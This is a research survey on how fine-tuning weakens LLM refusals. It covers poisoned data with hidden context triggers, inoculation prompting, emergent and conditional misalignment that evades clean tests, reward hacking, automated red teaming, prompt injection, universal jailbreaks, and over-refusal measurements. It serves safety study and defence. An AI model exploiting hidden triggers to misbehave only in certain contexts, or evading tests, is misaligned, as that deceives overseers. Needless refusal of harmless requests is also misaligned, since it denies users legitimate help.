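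The shallow openings and the refusal directions don't explain why training on mathematics, for example, should affect refusals at all. If safety depends on only a few directions among a large model's billions of weights, an unrelated update should almost always have little effect on it. In a model with $n$ weights, a random update puts on average a fraction $d/n$ of its squared length into any given set of $d$ directions. With ten sensitive directions and 8 billion weights, that is about one part in 800 million.

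Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that an update can miss these directions at first and still drift into them. They measure safety by the average log-probability that the model gives to the responses its developer wants. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, the loss of safety is approximately

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta.$$

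The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly the model's predictions on safety-related requests respond to small weight changes in each direction. A weight change of the same size can be harmless in one direction and very damaging in another.

The argument depends on three conditions. Low-rank sensitivity means that $F$ is large in only a few directions, so movement along those directions causes nearly all the damage. Initial orthogonality means that the first fine-tuning update is almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions, so a check at the start of training would find little wrong. Curvature coupling means that the update turns towards the sensitive directions as training proceeds.

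The last condition follows from the path that the weights take. If $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, then after a short training time $t$ the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + \dots$$

The first term is movement in the original direction, which misses the sensitive region. The second term is the bend in the path. The gradient differs from place to place, so each step slightly alters the direction of the next. If the part of $Hg$ in the sensitive directions, weighted by how sensitive they are, has size at least $\gamma$, the weighted drift is at least about $\gamma t^2/2$. Putting this into the formula for lost safety gives

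$$\Delta u \gtrsim \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8},$$

leaving out the small initial overlap and higher-order terms. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. If the first update already pointed into the sensitive directions, the drift would grow in proportion to $t$ and the damage to $t^2$, so doubling the time would only multiply it by four.

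The mathematics assumes that training follows a smooth path and, in its main form, that the original model already matches the developer's wishes perfectly. It covers only a short period of unknown length at the start of training.

Springer and colleagues' experiments support low-rank sensitivity: in the small Qwen and Llama models they tested, a few directions had far more influence than the rest. They also measured how much each finished update overlapped with these sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the overlap was generally higher for the datasets that did more damage, with one exception. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship. They did not measure curvature coupling, which they considered to require too much computation. The overlap of a finished update can't be used to measure it, because an update that pointed toward the sensitive directions from the start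 would also overlap with them.

They call the loss of safety inevitable when their conditions hold, but those conditions may often not be met. Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.11 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5 before any fine-tuning, and 1.10 after LoRA fine-tuning on either dialogue summaries or mathematics.

Guo and colleagues also found that a few directions dominate the curvature. The strongest accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions. But they describe a safe model as flat rather than sharp. Extra refusal training reduced the curvature roughly a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it in the last layer, by a factor of 11.2 for refusals and 1.2 for science questions.

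These curvature figures may partly reflect how well the model fits the refusals used to measure them. Guo and colleagues calculated curvature from the gradients of refusal responses, and took the requests from the same data used for the extra refusal training. A model that gives those refusals a probability near 1 has gradients near 0, so it will look flat. Once fine-tuning makes the refusals less likely, the gradients grow and the model looks sharp again. The sharpness would then be a result of the damage rather than its cause. This can't fully explain the figures, because curvature kept falling in the middle layers while it rose in the last ones.

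### What explains damage from harmless data

Some harmless datasets weaken refusals much more than others. Cao and colleagues trained LoRA versions of models on several such datasets. Everyday instructions from Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 cases, those from Dolly in 18 of 21, and programming instructions in 15 of 21. Mathematics and medical questions mostly had little effect, although mathematics weakened refusals in OLMo 2 13B with all three random seeds. Springer and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Qwen3-1.7B, where mathematics weakened refusals more than either Alpaca or dialogue summaries. None of the explanations predicts this pattern, which seems to depend on the model as well as the data.

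A model can lose its refusals without training on examples whose gradients directly oppose safety, though such examples can make the damage worse. One older idea is that a few unusual examples of this kind do the harm. Guo and colleagues tested this idea by fine-tuning three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. With one measure of conflict, the unsafe reply rates were 53–55%, compared with 63–83% for random examples. With another, they were 62–71%, and one version did worse than it did with random examples.

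The best-supported explanation combines the shallow openings with the probe results. A model selects the opening of every reply at the same point, just before the first word. Harmless training changes that selection quickly, while the model's ability to recognise a harmful request survives. This would also explain why Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring unsafe replies back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones. The explanation doesn't require curvature, because training a model to answer every ordinary request directly could affect harmful requests from the first update.

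The timing also favours early, direct damage. In the runs that Cao and colleagues tracked, models with weakened refusals showed about 40% of their eventual rise in harmful answers by the end of the first eighth of training. If the damage had grown with the fourth power of time throughout, only about 1/4,000 of it would have occurred by then. The rate of harmful answers is not the same quantity as $\Delta u$, and the fourth-power law might still hold over the first few updates, but it can't describe the whole run.

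Better experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could test whether the depth of safety training matters by giving two copies of a model equal amounts of it, one shallow and one deep, and then fine-tuning both on the same harmless data. They could test whether the change just before the answer causes the loss of refusals by restoring only the activation's refusal direction at that point in a damaged model and checking whether refusals return.

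Researchers could test the curvature account by plotting $\Delta u$ against training time on logarithmic scales over the first few updates. The slope should be near 4 if curvature is responsible and near 2 if the first update already overlaps with the sensitive directions. They could also measure $Hg$ directly in a small model, since software can calculate this product without building the full matrix $H$.

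## Fixed prompt text and behaviour tied to a context

Some poisoned data repeats the same prompt text across many training examples, perhaps as a standing instruction or as part of the user's message, and pairs it with responses the developer would not want. The model learns to respond that way when the text appears, but may still refuse when the text is absent.

Much of the evidence about how models learn such conditional behaviour comes from safety research in which developers add a fixed instruction to training data to stop an unwanted behaviour from spreading. These experiments are good evidence about how a context comes to control behaviour, but weaker evidence about how often refusals would fail, because most of them measured bad answers to everyday questions rather than compliance with harmful requests.

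### How repeated text becomes a condition

A toy model with two adjustable numbers is enough to produce the effect. Let $c(x)$ be 1 if the input contains the repeated text and 0 if it does not, and let the probability of the unwanted behaviour be

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(b + w\,c(x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $b$ sets the tendency towards the unwanted behaviour in every context, and $w$ adds to it when the text is present. An example that pairs the text with the behaviour has a loss of $-\log p$, whose derivative with respect to each of $b$ and $w$ is $-(1-p)$. An update therefore raises $b$ and $w$ equally, which makes the behaviour more likely in every context.

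The training data can also include ordinary examples, without the text, in which the model behaves well. Their loss is $-\log(1-p)$, which depends only on $b$, so training on them pushes $b$ down. The model can fit all the data with a low $b$ and a high $w$. At $b=-5$ and $w=6$, the unwanted behaviour has a probability of 0.7% without the text and 73% with it. Harmless examples can therefore help to hide the poison.

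A standard safety test sends plain requests, for which $c(x)=0$. Sending more of them, or repeating each one, only improves the estimate of $b$. Real models are more complicated, because they can respond to a topic, a format or a single word as well as an exact phrase.

This can happen without anyone planting the text. Murray, Qi and colleagues (*Chunky Post-Training*, 2026) point out that developers assemble post-training data from separate batches, each with its own vocabulary and formatting, and that models learn accidental links between these features and the responses. When asked whether 5+8=13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 5+8=13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers, apparently because of the financial words.

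The team used software to search for prompts that produced mistaken refusals. For four of the seven models tested, all 75 final prompts did so. The search kept the worst cases, so this rate doesn't apply to normal use, but the result suggests that refusals in commercial models already depend partly on surface features. Murray and colleagues traced several failures of this general kind in Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to patterns in the fine-tuning examples.

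### Inoculation prompting

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may later give dangerous medical advice or praise Nazis. Inoculation prompting tries to prevent this by including in the training examples an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. Developers leave the instruction out when they use the finished model.

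In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested this on two harmless traits by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the fine-tuned model answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. Adding an instruction that described the assistant as evil likewise reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and two other datasets, while the model still learned the narrow task.

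They also tested it against poisoned data that paired a special marker in the user's message with insecure code. An instruction saying that the model misbehaved when given an unusual token largely prevented the marker from causing misalignment in later tests. The instruction did not name the marker, and the team did not need to know which examples were poisoned. Instructions that did not mention a trigger were much less effective, so a developer would still have to suspect what kind of poisoning was present.

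The proposed mechanism is that training changes the model less when the instruction already makes the unwanted response likely. In the toy model, the size of an update is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of that response. If the instruction raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.9, the update shrinks from 0.99 to 0.1. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) propose the same explanation in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They found that the instructions that drew out the most bad behaviour before training generally gave the best protection, although the relationship was noisy.

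The meaning of the instruction matters too. In Tan and colleagues' tests, an instruction with nearly the same wording but no mention of insecure code gave no protection. They also taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. Telling the model that it was Bob then inoculated it against Spanish. The same procedure with Alice, a character who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect.

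Tan and colleagues also raise the less comforting possibility that the model learns the habit but ties it to the instruction. In the toy model, $w$ would rise while $b$ stayed low. Both processes may occur. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026), inoculation cut emergent misalignment in three models with 6.9 billion parameters from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and some protection remained when the test included the training instruction. If the models had only tied the habit to the instruction, including it should have removed all the protection.

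Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The technique also requires developers to know in advance which behaviour they want to avoid.

The most important reported use of inoculation was at Anthropic. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the company's researchers reported in 2025 that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in a production reinforcement-learning setting, and that Anthropic had started using it to train Claude. The unwanted behaviour was reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. The researchers tested the models without the training instruction, so the figure doesn't show what happens when a user's prompt resembles that instruction.

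### Clean tests and hidden misalignment

Dubiński and colleagues tested what happens when prompts resemble the training data. They used eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, collected 100 answers to each, and had another language model grade them. They then asked the questions again with some feature of the training data added.

| Training data | Model | Feature added to the test | Misaligned answers without it | With it |
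|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes | GPT-4o | Sea or fishing theme | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| Ordinary chat mixed with insecure code | GPT-4o | Answer formatted as code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% and 25.0% in two mixtures |
| Ordinary chat mixed with insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Answer formatted as code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% and 43.3% in two mixtures |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Teaching context | Near 0% | 7.1% |
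| Insecure code, followed by 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Answer formatted as code | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The recipe data consistently linked fish with poison but contained no fixed phrase. The damage spread beyond cooking, and the model also gave bad answers about earning money in the maritime industry. It did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A developer who ran both the plain questions and TruthfulQA would have found nothing wrong.

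In the insecure-code experiment, the rate with the code format was already above 20% when ordinary chat made up most of the data. The average rate rose further as the share of insecure code increased, but on some questions the rate peaked and then fell. The team trained six models instead of the usual three for three of the mixtures, and the gap between the peak and the low point was too large to attribute to chance. An average over eight questions can therefore hide a severe failure on one of them.

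Later training on ordinary chat helped much more than mixing similar chat into the original data. The remaining 0.41% is about ten answers in 2,400, which came from two of the eight questions. It is still about ten times the rate without the code format. Similarly, in the toy model, lowering $b$ also lowers $b+w$, so the behaviour becomes rarer in both contexts, but the gap between them remains.

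Harmless training seems to leave more misalignment in contexts it does not cover. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment by the Anthropic team on models that had learned to reward hack. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original effect remained when the models carried out tasks as agents.

Inoculation could also leave conditional behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction that described it as evil. The model gave few misaligned answers when tested without a standing instruction, but harmless-sounding instructions, such as one to seek the truth, brought back substantial misalignment. The same instructions did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

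One dataset paired innocuous personal facts, which together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with a distinctive formatting request. After ordinary fine-tuning on this data, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of replies when the prompt included that request. Inoculating the model by adding an instruction about playing unexpected characters during fine-tuning cut this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. Putting the instruction back in the prompt after training raised the rate to nearly 100%, well above the rate without inoculation. Even an instruction never to play such characters brought the persona back in many replies.

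These effects varied widely. With one loosely related instruction, some of the inoculated models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in 90% of replies. A different inoculation instruction suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar wording revived it. GPT-4o showed almost none of the effect that the teaching context had on GPT-4.1.

The choice of model also mattered in an experiment on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B and found 3 misaligned answers among 721 when the test used a harmless instruction similar to the training one. Dubiński and colleagues had also found a low rate for that model and dataset. The replication used a single training run and eight questions, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

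Who wrote the training responses may explain part of the difference between these results and Anthropic's. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own responses, to which it already assigns a high probability. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this with the trivia data by training models on their own wrong answers. With GPT-4.1, the exact training instruction then produced misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model wrote the answers. Harmless and opposite instructions no longer produced any misalignment. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. In the two models for which the team varied this systematically, conditional misalignment grew with the loss on the training responses, as expected if a model has more to learn from less likely responses.

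Including reasoning in the training data may also help. When given the training instruction, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on answers written without reasoning, and 3.1% after training on answers with their reasoning included. The rate was 6.3% after training on answers that another model had reasoned about but whose reasoning was deleted, so most of the improvement came from something other than the reasoning text itself.

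### Leaky boundaries

Ordinary words in an inoculation instruction overlap in meaning with what users write. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid this by inventing a token with no previous meaning. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents about AI systems that misbehave in a special mode marked by the token and behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with the token in the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation.

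Without the token, the protected model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for an unprotected model. The team then told the model in plain English that it was in a special mode, without using the token.

| Mode named in the system prompt | Risky advice | Average over six other safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

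The word "quarantine" alone removed all the protection against risky advice. Before the risky-advice training, all four prompts gave the same rates, 0% and 2%, so the words alone were not enough to cause the behaviour. One of the six other tests was StrongREJECT, so this is one of the few experiments here that included harmful requests, although the average does not separate them from the other tests.

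The invented token did not outperform ordinary inoculation prompting. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues rewarded models both for giving risky advice and for following detailed formatting instructions. Adding similar formatting instructions to the test questions then increased misalignment noticeably in models trained with the invented token, but hardly at all in those trained with ordinary inoculation. A developer may therefore guard one feature of the training context while the behaviour is tied to another.

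Similar wording is only a rough guide to which prompts will bring a behaviour back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked inside two Qwen2.5 models instead. For each test prompt $t$, they calculated

$$a(t) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\cos\big(h(q,t),\,\mu\big),$$

where $h(q,t)$ is the activation just before the model answers question $q$, and $\mu$ is the average activation over the inoculated training examples. A high value means that the prompt puts the model in a state close to the one it was in during training.

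They then ranked the prompts by this measure and by how much bad behaviour each produced, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree exactly. For emergent misalignment, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.77 in the two models, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 when prompts were ranked by similarity of meaning. For a habit of writing in capitals, they were 0.90 and 0.92, while similarity of meaning had slightly negative correlations.

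This helps explain why an instruction with the opposite meaning can act as a trigger, since it may leave the model in much the same internal state. Kwon and colleagues showed that the measure predicts triggers, but they did not alter the activations to test whether the similarity makes an instruction act as a trigger. The method also requires access to the weights and training examples.

### Consistency training as a remedy

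If a model behaves well without a cue and badly with it, developers can train it to behave the same way in both cases, a method called consistency training. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied this method to three open models that they had inoculated while fine-tuning them on harmful advice. They first collected each model's answers without a system prompt. Then they put the inoculation instruction back and trained the model to give the same answers.

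On dangerous sports advice, the models had given misaligned answers 28.9–40.4% of the time when the instruction was restored, depending on the model. Consistency training on at most 200 examples per model brought this close to zero, and the rate without the instruction stayed near zero. The same amount of training on everyday instructions helped only partly, so additional fine-tuning alone does not explain the improvement.

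The remedy also worked on many prompts that the models had not trained on. Models trained on sports advice gave at most 3% misaligned answers to every rewording or indirect version of the instruction. Those trained on medical and financial advice gave at most 4% and 2% respectively on all the prompts tested, except the strongest one that openly asked for malice. These figures are averages over the three models, so one model could have done worse.

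This method is hard to use against poisoned data because the developer must know the cue before pairing it with good answers. Gautam and colleagues knew the cue because they had written it. Consistency training also copies whatever the model does without the cue, so it can't repair a model that misbehaves without the cue too. One of their versions filtered out misaligned answers before training, which reduces the risk of copying them if the grader catches them.

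*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested a change to the original training instead. Adding examples in which GPT-4.1 reported on itself, alongside inoculation, reduced the spread of misalignment to related prompts. This doesn't require a separate repair for each cue, as consistency training does, but the test covered only one dataset and eight system-prompt conditions.

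### Testing with contexts from the training data

These results give developers a practical reason to keep the fine-tuning data at hand when they test a model. They can take standing instructions, formats and topics from the data and attach them to the harmful requests in an ordinary safety test. For a context $c$, a useful measure is

$$\big[R_{\text{new}}(c)-R_{\text{new}}(\varnothing)\big]-\big[R_{\text{old}}(c)-R_{\text{old}}(\varnothing)\big],$$

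where $R$ is the average harmfulness score, "new" and "old" refer to the model after and before fine-tuning, and $\varnothing$ means that the tester adds no context. The second bracket matters because some contexts make any model more compliant. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, naming a quarantine mode raised risky advice by 30 percentage points after fine-tuning and by nothing before it, so the whole increase came from the training.

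Developers should also search the data for repeated text. They can count the word sequences that many examples share, then check whether the responses that accompany a given sequence differ from the rest. Repetition alone is weak evidence of poisoning, because many harmless datasets use one standing instruction throughout. The search would have missed the link between fish and poison, which had no fixed wording. Testing a sample of topics and formats, along with reworded and opposite versions of any suspicious instruction, covers some of that gap.

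A tester needs many answers to find rare behaviour, even with the right context. At the 0.41% rate that remained after 10,000 ordinary chats, 100 independent answers have about a one-in-three chance of including a misaligned one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 730 answers. If the failures come from only a few questions, the tester also has to ask those questions.

As Dubiński and colleagues say, an outside tester who cannot see the training data is unlikely to guess the cue. Automated auditors can try many contexts, but a regulator would do better to ask the developer for samples of the data, or at least for the standing instructions and formats it contains.

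## Automated iterative prompting and its use in safety testing

A developer can search a dataset for wording that many examples share, but data from automated iterative prompting may have no shared wording. The software keeps revising its prompts, so the examples may contain requests for the same harmful thing phrased in hundreds of different ways.

This variety makes lists of known phrases much less useful. A filter that looks for one phrase can catch every example that repeats it, but it misses examples reworded without it. Adding phrases to the list also flags more harmless text, and more sophisticated filters have a similar problem. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) notes that safety-related keywords can make models refuse harmless requests, and that jailbreak detectors face the same tension between safety and usability.

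Defenders can still look for the intent that the reworded requests share and for the many attempts it takes to find one that works. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), repeated attempts to get prohibited biological or chemical help can lead the company to monitor an account more closely, restrict it or ban it. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can label each end user's traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

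Even a weak filter becomes informative over many attempts. Suppose it flags 10% of harmful attempts and 1% of harmless messages, independently each time. A user who makes 30 harmful attempts has a 96% chance of being flagged at least once, but a harmless user who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance. If the provider waits for three flags before reviewing an account, it reviews 59% of such harmful users and 8% of such harmless ones. Real flags are not independent, since someone with a legitimate job in toxicology may set off the filter every day.

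A provider sees these attempts only if they happen on its own service. If someone ran the search on a different model, a fine-tuning provider sees only the finished dataset and has to judge it by what the examples ask for and how the responses answer.

### Automated red teaming

Developers run the same kind of loop on their own models. Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and automated red teaming uses software for much of that work. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an article about the company's automated attacker of the same name, explains that human exercises take a lot of time and can't produce enough varied examples for training.

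OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to find prompt injections, which are instructions meant to override a model's legitimate ones, often placed in a web page or email that the model reads. In a copy of a public red-teaming contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) caution in the accompanying paper, *GPT-Red*, that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

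Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a search for them that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. The best jailbreak found succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with OpenAI's safeguards switched on. After OpenAI added more protections, its success rate fell to 0%.

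Developers also keep old jailbreaks and rerun them on each new model. This regression testing takes less work than a new search, and it would also be useful after fine-tuning.

### From failures to training examples

Adversarial safety training uses the failures that red teaming finds to teach a model to respond safely. In the supervised version, the developer pairs each prompt with a refusal or another safe response and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. *AutoRed* (2025) tested this with 2,000 automatically generated prompts and refusals written by GPT-4o. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B Instruct was much harder to attack with prompts from the same generator, and its score on a conversation test barely changed. *AutoRed* attributes the improvement to the similar style of the training and test prompts, so the result is weak evidence of protection against other attacks.

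Reinforcement learning doesn't need prewritten responses, because a grader scores the model's own answers. The developer has to include harmless prompts as well, because a model trained only on harmful ones could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

Developers usually train an attacker, use its prompts to train the defender, and then repeat the process. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues for training both at the same time, because a model's weaknesses change as it learns.

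Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, offer a mathematical reason to do so. Let $r(x,y)$ be the grader's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, with negative scores for unsafe responses and 0 for a bare refusal. The attacker tries to lower the average score and the defender tries to raise it:

$$\min_{A}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A,\;y\sim D(x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

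At an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, every response must score at least 0. The defender can always refuse, so its average score is at least 0. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker could send that prompt every time and push the average below 0, which contradicts the equilibrium.

The guarantee covers only what the grader rates as safe, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* disputes the premise that one side's gain is always the other's loss, since an incoherent reply, for example, is useless to both.

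### Fewer successful attacks, and the cost

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Two common tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, contain many requests like this. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) examines over-refusal and harmful compliance together. Developers need both figures to tell whether a model has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or just refuses more often.

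Liu and colleagues measured both. They had one model act as attacker and defender, starting from 26,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless. A separate model, WildGuard, judged the results. The table gives the percentages before and after training for disguised harmful requests, harmless requests written in a similar style, and the harmless part of XSTest.

| Model | Harmful replies to disguised requests | Harmless requests in similar style answered | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
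|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 87.2 → 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 94.8 → 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 95.6 → 96.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 92.4 → 94.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 99.1 → 24.0 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 98.8 → 92.0 |

The four ordinary models became much safer and refused slightly fewer XSTest requests, though they refused more of the harmless requests written to look suspicious. The version of Llama with its refusals removed most resembles a model damaged by harmful fine-tuning. Training restored most of its refusals, but it then refused about a fifth of the suspicious-looking harmless requests. The developer of a damaged model might do better to go back to an undamaged copy, if one exists.

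The disguised requests came from the same collection as the training prompts. The ordinary Llama model's rate of harmful replies fell less steeply on jailbreaks from another collection, HarmBench, from 25.9% to 14.4%. A separate attack system that adapts over several turns still succeeded against the trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model 66% of the time, down from 76%.

Some methods improve safety but make the model refuse far more harmless requests. When Liu and colleagues tried one called LLM-LAT on Llama 3.1 8B, it almost eliminated harmful replies, but the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. The attack success rate alone would not have shown that the model had become nearly useless.

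OpenAI tested a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on jailbreak prompts collected from automated attackers, with the model's surrounding filters removed. Astra refused 97.3% of prompts about high-risk biology, compared with 5.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For cybersecurity, the figures were 91.5% and 59.0%. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

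The comparison makes Astra look better than it should, because the attackers had instructions to defeat earlier GPT models. Prompts chosen because they work against one model tend to work less well against another, even if the second is no safer. OpenAI also reports an improvement against attackers that adapt to the model they are attacking, which is better evidence that Astra is safer.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. That increase may be reasonable where the biology is dangerous, but biologists doing legitimate work would notice it.

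In OpenAI's broader tests, Astra refused fewer harmless requests overall than its predecessors, so unnecessary refusals seem concentrated in sensitive subjects. Before the release, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards would get in the way of legitimate users more than it ultimately intended.

### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. As the models learned to refuse harmful prompts, they also refused more harmless ones that looked similar. The two larger models responded safely to over 90% of harmful prompts by the end, but all three refused more than 20% of the harmless look-alikes.

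They explain this with a measure of how much training on one prompt $x$ changes the model's response to another prompt $x'$. If $z(x)$ is the list of scores the model gives to each possible first token, the measure is

$$K(x',x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}.$$

When $K$ is large, the same weight changes affect both prompts, so learning to refuse $x$ also makes a refusal of $x'$ more likely. Lu and colleagues found that $K$ was high between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes, and that ordinary safety training did little to lower it.

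Lu and colleagues' remedy adds a stage before safety training that pushes the model's activations for the two groups apart. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmless OR-Bench requests answered rose from 34% to 71%, while the safety score fell by only one percentage point, to 94%. Adding harmless look-alikes to the safety data instead raised the share answered to 53%. The extra stage lowered answer quality somewhat, since a grader preferred the resulting model's answers to the ordinary safety-trained model's 45.8% of the time. They also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so an evasive answer could be counted as a helpful one.

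Better-chosen data can reduce over-refusal without a separate stage. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) takes the innocent parts of harmful prompts and builds harmless training examples from them. One version of Llama 2 refused far fewer harmless requests with 248 of these examples than with about 22,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the stock refusal in a safety response from the explanation that follows, and finds that the stock refusal contributes significantly to over-refusal. This fits the earlier evidence that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of a reply.

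These tests leave out some contested refusals, so a good score doesn't show that a model handles them well. *Blind Refusal* (2026) points out that the tests count a refusal as wrong only when the request is harmless. They don't cover requests for help getting around an unjust or absurd rule, where refusing may be wrong even though the request involves breaking that rule.

### Coverage, grading errors and overfitting

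Automated red teaming can reveal a model's weaknesses, but a search that finds none is weak evidence that none exist. During the testing of GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, despite OpenAI's very large automated search. The institute's testers could see more of the safeguards than an ordinary attacker can. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

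Training against one kind of attack may also do little for another. OpenAI used GPT-Red's prompt injections to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Yet the model resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 did. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks that seek harmful content, which probably explains part of the difference.

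Grading errors matter more as a model gets safer. Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 20% of replies are harmful, about 92% of its flags are correct. If only 0.5% are harmful, about 18% are correct. A developer who trains the model on the flagged replies without checking them will teach it to avoid harmless answers. An attacker trained with the same grader makes this worse, because it can learn to elicit harmless replies that the grader wrongly flags instead of harmful ones.

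Liu and colleagues checked whether their improvement depended on WildGuard by training Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard. Most safety scores improved further, including those that WildGuard assigned. They also used other graders for the adaptive attacks. These checks make it unlikely that the models had merely learned to score well with one judge, although different judges can make the same mistakes.

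A defender overfits when it learns to resist the attacks in its training data but remains vulnerable to new ones. Liu and colleagues found that a defender trained on fixed attacks resisted those attacks almost perfectly but did worse on unfamiliar tests than one trained with a changing opponent. Attackers also overfit. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attempts, while no tactic exceeded 30% when both sides learned together. Wallace and colleagues found that training against several different defenders also kept the attacker from settling on a narrow style.

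Developers can detect overfitting by keeping some attacks out of training. For GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested on the stronger half. They also held back whole datasets and all coding-agent tasks. The model resisted more than half the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. These scores are well below its near-perfect results elsewhere, partly because the team kept some of the hardest attacks for testing.

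## How attack effectiveness carries between models

People who attack a model often develop their material on a surrogate, a model studied in place of one that is harder to access. Hosted models have filters and account monitoring, but anyone can download an open-weight model and test it as often as they like. Transfer is the extent to which an attack that works on one model also works on another. Defenders also rely on transfer when they use test results from one model to judge a related model they haven't tested.

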